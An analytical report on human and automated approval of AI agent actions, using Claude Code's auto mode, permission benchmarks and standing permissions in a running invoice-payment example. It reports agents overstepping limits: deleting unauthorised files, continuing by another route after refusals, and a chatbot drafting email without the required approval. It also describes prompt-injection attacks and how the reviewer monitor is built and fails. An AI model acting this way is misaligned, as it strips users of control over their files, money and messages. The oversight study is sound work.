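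The small fall in approvals of harmless requests could matter a lot. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and the rates from the study still apply. With the ledger, people would stop about three more unsafe requests than with the ordinary prompt, but they would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones and, going by the median times, spend about 47 more hours on review. By the earlier cost test, that is worthwhile only when an unsafe request could cause a large loss. The real rates would probably differ, because people who rarely see an unsafe request are likely to become less suspicious.

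Other evidence that organisation helps comes from models acting as reviewers. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, used fixed rules to group an agent's recorded actions with the requests and results they belonged to. In most of the tests, the eight models were better at identifying decisions that a user should check, and at finding the evidence for them, with the grouped record than with the original material. Models and people may struggle with long logs for different reasons, so this can't replace a larger study with people.

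### Clear summaries and false confidence

A good summary may also make people more confident without making them more accurate. The best evidence for this comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each.

In the first study, people used the standard display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. When the task was to compare aquarium ticket prices, 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three people noticed.

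The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays used different tasks, so the exact difference between these figures isn't reliable. But several people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, so a sensible sequence of steps can distract people from a mistake in one of them.

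The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements. It gave each requirement a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the evidence. Each person reviewed four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

With the new display, people took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 77.1%. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The size of that increase is very uncertain because the study had so few people, but it is still worrying because confident reviewers have little reason to check an answer again.

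Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. The ledger avoids this problem because it relies on recorded events and shows no verdict. The tasks also differed, since the study's participants reviewed finished answers while the ledger's users decided on pending actions.

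In Hossain and colleagues' study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result, was 0.143 for the ledger and 0.164 for the log (lower is better). That is mildly encouraging, but the study didn't include deliberately wrong summaries, so it doesn't show whether people would catch a confident mistake by the monitor. The researchers call for a study of that question.

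Links to evidence probably help approvers more than a persuasive explanation does. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often people were right when an AI model's answer was wrong. They were right only 31.8% of the time when the answer came with sources alone, 17.2% with an explanation alone, and 21.8% with neither.

Approvers also have to know what to look for in the evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

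For Maria, a link to the invoice is therefore less useful than the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date of the change and the email that requested it. Before relying on the display, her firm could also test whether she notices a practice request in which the summary shows the usual account but the linked invoice shows a different one.

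## How well people review, and review by a model instead

A clear display helps only if Maria reads it. She may check the account number on the first request of the morning and click through the fiftieth without looking. Anthropic tested how often people do this and concluded that an automated reviewer should handle most approvals in its coding tool, Claude Code. The reviewer is a model that allows, blocks or escalates actions in place of a person.

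### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which the company published in August. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with the agent. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

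The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so they caught about 5% of its misses. A firm that had people like these check everything auto mode allowed would gain very little.

People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not account for the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. It also can't explain most of the failures, since people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

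The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, but people also often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The prompts contained coding commands, which are harder to read than a request to pay a named supplier 4,800 euros. Anthropic ran the comparison and also sells the product that performed best in it.

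People did much better in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. In Yan's study, people who reviewed every action in a simulated day spent about eight seconds on each and blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with an ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests. Both studies used short sessions and everyday tasks. Bad requests were also common, making up seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study and half of the requests in the other. A person who has just seen two suspicious requests will probably look harder at the next one.

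Maria's requests are similar in content to Yan's, but fraudulent invoices are rare, as the dangerous command was in Anthropic's test. Her catch rate could be anywhere between the two results, and the only way to measure it would be to test her with practice requests.

The difference matters a great deal for the expected-loss rule, which earlier assumed that the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments. The next table keeps the other invented figures, one wrong payment in 1,000 and a cost of 1 euro per prompt, and puts in Anthropic's rates:

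| Share of wrong payments caught | Expected loss avoided on a 10,000-euro payment | Smallest payment that justifies a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed earlier) | 9.00 euros | about 1,100 euros |
| 17% (early in a session) | 1.70 euros | about 5,900 euros |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 0.50 euros | 20,000 euros |

Asking a fresh reviewer about a 10,000-euro payment is still worthwhile, but asking a tired one costs twice what it saves. Maria's 4,800-euro invoice wouldn't justify a prompt at either of the lower rates. The firm should still check such invoices, because a single attack can make a wrong payment far more likely than one in 1,000, but it would need a better form of review than a long queue of prompts.

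### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people click by reflex. The experiment makes that plausible, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

Approval rates alone don't measure how well people review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users approve. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would approve 97% and miss nearly all the bad ones. Another could also approve 97% by refusing all 10 bad requests and 20 harmless ones that they wanted done differently. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were bad, so the planted command is better evidence than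 the approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because agents may have started to propose fewer bad actions.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This is plausible because a plan comes before the work, when changes are easy to make, and usually describes the approach in ordinary language. A request to run one command interrupts work already under way, and the user has often approved several like it.

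But users also routinely reject plans in order to edit them. A user who would prefer a different design sends the plan back even if it is safe. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but it is weak evidence of how many dangerous steps they would notice.

### Habit and trust

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported, so the real share who read carefully is probably lower.

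A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar. "After that, I stopped caring," he or she said. Another said it was exhausting to read and approve each request. Deadlines also made people less careful. A developer with three hours to deliver something said he wouldn't read any of it and would test the result later.

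Other people had reasons to relax. About 57% were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. Controlled environments also made people more comfortable. It makes sense for a developer to approve requests quickly when the agent can only work on a disposable copy of the code.

Habit and trust both produce a long row of approvals, so they look identical in a log. The researchers therefore warn against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. For example, Maria might approve 200 supplier payments in a month because she is too busy to review them carefully, not because she wants software to approve them for her.

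About three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. This works only if they notice which requests are risky, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to notice even when the command was plainly dangerous. The same problem arose years earlier with browser security warnings. Research cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people pay less attention to these warnings after repeated exposure.

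### How the automated reviewer works

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in early 2026, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, on the assumption that the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. The reviewer checks most other actions, including running system commands, making web requests, calling outside tools and delegating work to other agents. Users can exempt narrow kinds of action with saved rules.

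The reviewer is a language model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results, because they can include web pages and files, where an attacker would plant instructions.

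The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

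When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user, or ends the session if the agent is running unattended. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, including sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

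A separate check scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like a planted instruction, the check adds a warning for the agent.

Hiding the tool results removes evidence the reviewer may need. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The same design would work poorly for Maria's invoices. The reviewer would see her instruction to "pay this month's invoices" and a call to pay 4,800 euros to an account, but not the invoice or the supplier's record. Unless the firm supplied that record separately, the reviewer couldn't notice that the account number had changed.

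### Why the error rates range from 6% to 81%

Published error rates for Claude Code's reviewer vary widely. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in running software systems, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In each task, the user's aim is clear, but the request doesn't specify which items the agent may touch. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

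These are the main results for Claude Code:

| Date | Published by | Test set | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | 52 real cases where an agent went too far; 10,000 routine calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not tested |
| April 2026 | Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks from AmPermBench | 81.0% of all; 70.3% of those the reviewer checked | 31.9% |
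| August 2026 | Anthropic | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | not tested |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Artificial attacks added to real coding sessions | 7%, down from 12% before improvements | not tested |
| November 2026 | Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks from AmPermBench | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |

Some of the gap between the 81% and the rest comes from actions the reviewer never checked. In the April test, 36.8% of the changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode let through without review. When the usual command for cleaning up files wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing the underlying records. Anthropic had assumed that dangerous actions would mostly be system commands.

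The rest of the gap depends mainly on what counts as an error. A command that sends passwords to a stranger is dangerous whatever the user said. In AmPermBench, a typical unauthorised action is deleting a colleague's old files after the user asked the agent to clear out the files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention that limit.

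Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters across the three products. The agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions, 132 of which broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. Codex's reviewer approved 93% of its agent's unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to a user called Alex and to one component. When they resubmitted the same actions, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the unauthorised ones. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions, with Claude Code's rate falling from 42% to 2%.

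So the high miss rates on these tasks mostly reflect missing instructions. A better model wouldn't necessarily help, and stronger models from the same companies did no better for Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code missed only one of 24 unauthorised actions, but this was because the model refused every second-stage request and the software treats a refusal as a block. With this reviewer, it also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another test, up from 23.

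The reviewers still made mistakes after the researchers had spelled out the limits. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. These approvals show a flaw in the decision rule, since the reviewer had already rated the actions as poorly authorised.

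Missing information caused other errors. In a shared test procedure with nine models, the reviewers missed 9% of unauthorised actions once the limits were explicit, and 2% when they could also read the tool results. For cancelled jobs, the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because only those results showed who owned the job. This counts against Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from its reviewer. But Yang and colleagues didn't test results with planted instructions, the main reason for hiding results, and Anthropic found that its reviewer did worse when it could read both the results and the agent's own text. A firm could perhaps get most of the benefit by giving the reviewer a few facts from a trusted database, such as the owner of each job.

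The 17% and 54% miss rates are both imprecise. The 17% is nine misses in 52 cases. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 actions three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. The apparent improvement from 70.3% in April to 54% in November could easily be due to chance.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 720 attacks using planted instructions against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so the resistance is mostly due to the models running the agent. In Codex, where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent, 19% of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% with one.

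The developer Simon Willison welcomed auto mode as better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) described an attack that he thought no version could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to use a second package to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job, but the second package steals data.

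### A model's approval and a person's consent

There are other reasons to use automated review besides the 89%. A model reviews the 500th request as thoroughly as the first and has no deadline to meet. It can also check every action cheaply, whereas people who get too many prompts often turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. Without a model's review, the agent's actions in those sessions would realistically go unreviewed.

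Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, those sessions would contain more such harm even if the review were equally good.

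The argument against review by a model starts from the fact that a person's approval authorises the action. In Yan's simulated day, one of the unrequested actions was buying $12 of travel insurance. If the traveller sees the offer and says yes, she has authorised the purchase. A model can estimate how likely she is to want insurance, but even a correct estimate doesn't mean that she agreed to buy it. If the purchase turns out badly, she can reasonably object that nobody asked her.

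Models are also weakest at judging what the user has consented to. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had allowed, it found that the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good. The 132 missing rules in AmPermBench support the same argument. A user who wants only her own files deleted knows this even if she didn't write it down, and the simplest way to find out is to ask her.

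This argument holds only if the person makes a real decision, though. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command presumably didn't want it to run, so their click wasn't real consent. Sending only the suspicious actions to a person doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another part of Yan's study, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, and people still approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

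The two sides would leave fairly similar decisions to people. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent in the user's browser, advises people to watch the agent closely or approve its actions manually when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved. In every mode, the agent needs explicit permission to change its permission settings, grant another program access or enter sensitive information, and it may not make purchases or permanently delete files. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own code but personally reviews each comment the agent makes on colleagues' work.

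Someone who puts consent first could accept all of that and let a model screen routine work such as file searches and test runs. They would still keep people in charge of any action that commits the principal to somebody else, such as a payment, a contract or a public statement. Maria's payment is on both lists.

The main disagreement is about defaults, which apply to users who never choose a mode. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 it is the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

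Anthropic's published data on auto mode comes only from Claude Code, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer judges an email to a client or a change to a shared calendar. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back a home address once it has been sent, as Matt Robb found with Muse. The advice to approve messages manually is sound, but a default mostly affects people who haven't read it. For apps that act on other people, the better default would be automated review for most actions and a person's approval for messages and commitments, at least until someone publishes comparable tests.

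### Fewer and better requests

If people catch more when they are asked less often, they should get fewer approval requests, and clearer instructions reduce the number. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code also finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%. The sentences stating the limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried user's instructions rarely are. Still, writing one sentence at the start takes less attention than reviewing dozens of requests, and an agent that is unsure of the limits could ask for that sentence.

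Software can also combine approval requests. The Anthropic guide describes a version of the browser agent in which the user first approves a plan listing the websites the agent may visit and the approach it will take. The agent then follows the plan but asks again before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or visits a website outside the list. Maria's software could collect the day's 12 supplier payments into one list, with any new account numbers at the top, and let her remove a payment before approving the rest. Each payment would still have its own digest.

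A merged request can hide a bad item among good ones. A reviewer may give 12 payments on one screen less attention in total than 12 separate requests.

A firm could also limit the number of requests each reviewer handles. Anthropic's results suggest that 50 in a row is too many for coding commands, and a careful firm might stop well before that. Requests over the limit have to wait or go to a colleague, because if they ran automatically, a compromised agent could use up Maria's quota with trivial requests and then send the fraudulent payment. A sudden flood of requests should also prompt the firm to pause the agent and find out what is wrong, much as auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks. The limit causes delays, so it suits invoices better than urgent repairs.

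*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether an action can be undone, and how, so that people can reserve their attention for permanent effects. It also recommends letting users choose between "not this command" and "don't try to do this at all" when they refuse a request. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which it stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether that route respected his decision. If users can only refuse individual commands, they may have to recognise and refuse the same idea several times, which adds to their fatigue.

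### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. According to the extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight* lists the remaining abilities: to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

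None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, moved the start of Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably falls into neither group, so the Act wouldn't by itself oblige Maria's firm to have her approve payments. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, so a firm can't escape the high-risk category by adding an approver, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains.

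Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of each action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. But it does require that "natural persons" can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, so an automated reviewer could assist the human overseers but couldn't replace them. A company would also struggle to defend a gate as effective if its reviewers refused only one in seven dangerous actions. Such test results could become important evidence in a dispute, which gives companies reasons both to test their reviewers and to avoid testing them.

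Awareness alone may do little to reduce automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Maria could take a course on automation bias and still face a queue too long to review properly.

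## Standing permissions and what they remove from oversight

Maria can shorten her queue without her manager's help by clicking "always allow", the button next to "approve" on the 4,800-euro payment. The software then makes later payments of the same kind without her approval. This frees up her afternoon, but no one at the firm looks at those payments any more.

### Four forms

The most familiar standing permission is the "always allow" button, but its scope depends on the product. In Anthropic's browser agent, it covers a whole website. The agent can then take many actions there without asking, apart from a few protected ones such as downloading a file. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, browser and apps, the button can cover a single connected tool, such as one that sends email. For Matt Robb, it covered every Marketplace message.

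A saved rule does the same job through a settings file. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any shell command that begins with "python". (The shell is the program that carries out typed commands.)

A bypass mode turns off approval for nearly everything. It is named "bypassPermissions" in Claude Code and "Skip all approvals" in Cowork, and programmers often call such a setting "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". According to Anthropic's documentation, the desktop version of Claude Code saves the mode a user picks in a local session and applies it to that folder from then on, so the choice can outlast the task that prompted it.

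Long-lived credentials are easy to overlook because nobody has to approve each use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) contrasts "ambient credentials", which are always available to the agent, with authority that covers one task and then expires. If a firm keeps its bank login on the server where its invoice agent runs, the agent can use that login at any hour, for anything the bank allows, whatever the approval settings in the agent's own software.

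Scheduled tasks often rely on standing permissions. The tasks run when the user is away and can't step in, so Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises against scheduling anything that sends messages, makes purchases or is otherwise hard to undo.

### One case seen, many unseen

When Maria approves one payment, she can see the supplier, the amount and the account. When she clicks "always allow", she also approves every later payment that matches. She can't assess those payments because they don't exist yet, and they will include some she would have refused.

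The two decisions can differ greatly in scope. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a request from Codex after a user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex proposed a script to do this and offered the option "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits text in whatever file it is given, so a user who wanted to change one word could end up approving edits to any file the agent can access.

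One approval can cover several calls without being a standing permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a single decision may take several calls to carry out. If the payment software needs one call to reserve the 4,800 euros and another to send them, Maria needs to approve only once, because both calls carry out the same decision. Next month's payment needs a new decision.

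A standing permission also removes information about what the agent is doing. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* found individual permission messages easy to understand but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing. Even someone who approves nearly every request may notice from the prompts that an agent has started on the wrong job.

The risk from unseen cases adds up. If a permission covers n actions and each has a chance p of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted action is:

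1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a permission covers 200 actions a month and one in 1,000 is unwanted. The chance of at least one unwanted action in a month is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over a year, with 2,400 actions, the chance rises to 91%.

But some unwanted actions would get through with a reviewer too. If the reviewer catches a share d of them, p in the formula becomes p × (1 − d). The table uses two catch rates from the studies described earlier:

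| Review of each action | At least one unwanted action in a month | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| None, under a standing permission | 18% | 91% |
| Catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did | 16% | 87% |
| Catches 60%, about the rate in Yan's study | 8% | 62% |

By this measure, Maria's firm gives up a lot if she reviews payments carefully and very little if she clicks through them.

The formula assumes that each action is independent, which is reasonable for occasional mistakes but not for an attack. An agent misled by a malicious email could make dozens of bad payments in an hour, and a plain "always allow" would let them all through. With a prompt for each payment, even an inattentive reviewer might wonder why there were suddenly so many.

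### How a permission's reach grows

Maria's permission can come to cover more than she intended even if nobody edits it.

Permission to run a general-purpose command is very broad from the start. A command that starts with "python" can run any program written in that language, so the rule `Bash(python:*)` also lets the agent delete files, read passwords and send them to an outside server. The rule can even defeat a prohibition elsewhere in the settings. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent that can't use `rm`, the ordinary delete command, can delete the same file through Python. Attackers have also used the options of apparently safe, pre-approved commands to write files and run their own code.

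When a permission covers a category of actions, new tools in that category extend it. In Yan's program, a user who allows "send" also allows it for messaging tools the agent discovers later. Plugins can add several abilities at once, and Anthropic warns that installing one can significantly expand what Claude can do.

A new source of data can have the same effect. Suppose the invoice agent can read only invoices, and Maria gives it standing permission to send email. IT later connects it to the payroll system. The email permission hasn't changed, but the agent could now send everyone's salary to a supplier.

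An agent can also stop needing a permission as its work changes. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to pass a new timeout setting from one file to another. At first the agent needs only the first file. It then needs the second file for one step, and not after that. The paper's system, Portico, withdraws access to the second file when the step ends. Without such a mechanism, the agent keeps that access for the rest of the session or longer.

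In an office, the same thing happens more slowly, as contracts end and suppliers change banks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, calls it "privilege drift" when a permission granted for one purpose silently comes to cover another. The survey found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them while an agent runs or let them expire with age. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid the problem only because their permissions reset.

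Hostile content is the most serious case, because an attacker can look for the actions that a permission covers. According to Anthropic's Cowork guidance, a planted instruction can succeed only if the agent reads something from outside the sources the user trusts and can take an action that could harm the user. Maria's agent reads strangers' emails all day, so the first condition always holds. A standing permission to make payments meets the second in advance. If the agent had to ask first, the attacker would also need Maria to approve the payment.

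### What users have saved

Programmers readily grant standing permissions, according to Anthropic's data on Claude Code. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers these two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice.

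If these are all percentages of active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people who had saved a shell rule had saved one that effectively lets an agent run any code. Most of them probably only wanted to stop the prompts about their test scripts. The share of active users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Besides the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures describe settings and don't measure harm. The 62% includes people who clicked the button once, and some bypass sessions may have run on a disposable copy of the code, with little to lose. Anthropic published the data as part of its case for auto mode, and programmers see far more prompts than someone like Maria. Still, a company whose agent has an approval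 gate can't assume that a person reviews each command.

The figures also predate the switch to auto mode as the default. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so the commands they would have allowed go to the automated reviewer. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

Cowork handles the same conflict differently. If a user has chosen "Always allow" for a connected tool, its actions don't need the user's approval. They also skip the automated check by a model, unless the tool's connector marks the tool as destructive.

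### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues give the best account of what can go wrong. They collected 290 public reports about coding agents and files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness not shown to have caused harm.

The researchers looked for causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. Problems with user review were a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do.

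One report shows how a permission can remain in force after the task it was granted for. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The model took a wrong action of its own in 130 reports, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Attackers were behind a minority of the reports, with planted instructions contributing to 21. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, some or all of the loss was permanent.

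We can't tell from this how much a standing permission raises the risk. For that, we would need the number of sessions with and without approval, and the harm in each. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This is only very rough evidence that unreviewed sessions cause no more than their share of trouble, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and come from people who chose to publish them.

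The study helps explain why people stop reviewing. Many coding tools run commands in an isolated environment, which often blocks legitimate work. Some tools then ask to rerun the failed command without isolation. After enough of these requests, users turn the isolation off altogether. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts push people to "always allow", so a badly designed gate can lead users to grant the permissions that make it useless.

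### Taking a permission back

A mistaken standing permission matters more if Maria can't easily withdraw it. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that once a Cowork user had let the agent read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw that access. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had access if the user reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent solutions were to block access through the computer's operating system, if it had a suitable setting, or to uninstall the app.

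New Cowork tasks on individual plans now run on Anthropic's servers and can reach a user's computer only while the desktop app is open. But Anthropic's safety guidance still doesn't describe a way to withdraw a folder permission from an old session, so this gap may remain.

Other permissions are easier to withdraw. In the browser agent's settings, users can see and revoke the sites they have always allowed. Companies also have a stronger control over Cowork's connected tools. According to Anthropic's guidance for Team and Enterprise plans, the option to always allow tools that can make changes is off by default. While it is off, the software ignores any "always allow" choices employees saved earlier and asks them to approve those tools for each task. The wording suggests that the old choices return if the company turns the option on, so permissions that employees have forgotten about may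 take effect again.

Setting a permission back to "ask" doesn't guarantee a prompt either. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and the chatbot still created a draft without asking. It said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The only way to prevent unapproved drafts was to block the tool entirely.

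Researchers have paid even less attention to revocation than companies have. Of the 21 proposed permission systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two learned rules from the user's decisions but gave the user no way to prevent or reverse this. Michael and Roesner point out that such systems are built on the assumption that a decision about one case holds for all future ones.

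Fully revoking a permission takes more than switching it off in the settings. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside people's online accounts, argues that revocation should also cancel active credentials and stop pending automated actions. Suppose Maria withdraws the invoice agent's payment permission while 12 payments are waiting in a queue. If the software checks permissions only when a payment joins the queue, all 12 will still go out.

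A payment may also be in progress when the permission is withdrawn. Withdrawal prevents the software from trying again, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that it leaves the result of the first attempt unknown.

### The case for standing permissions

Despite these problems, asking a person to approve every action can be worse, because attention is limited and standing permissions can save it for the decisions that matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions by default for routine, low-stakes tasks whose results are easy to reverse, as long as the system keeps checking that the permission is still justified and withdraws it automatically if it isn't.

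Many users make a similar distinction. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. But 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

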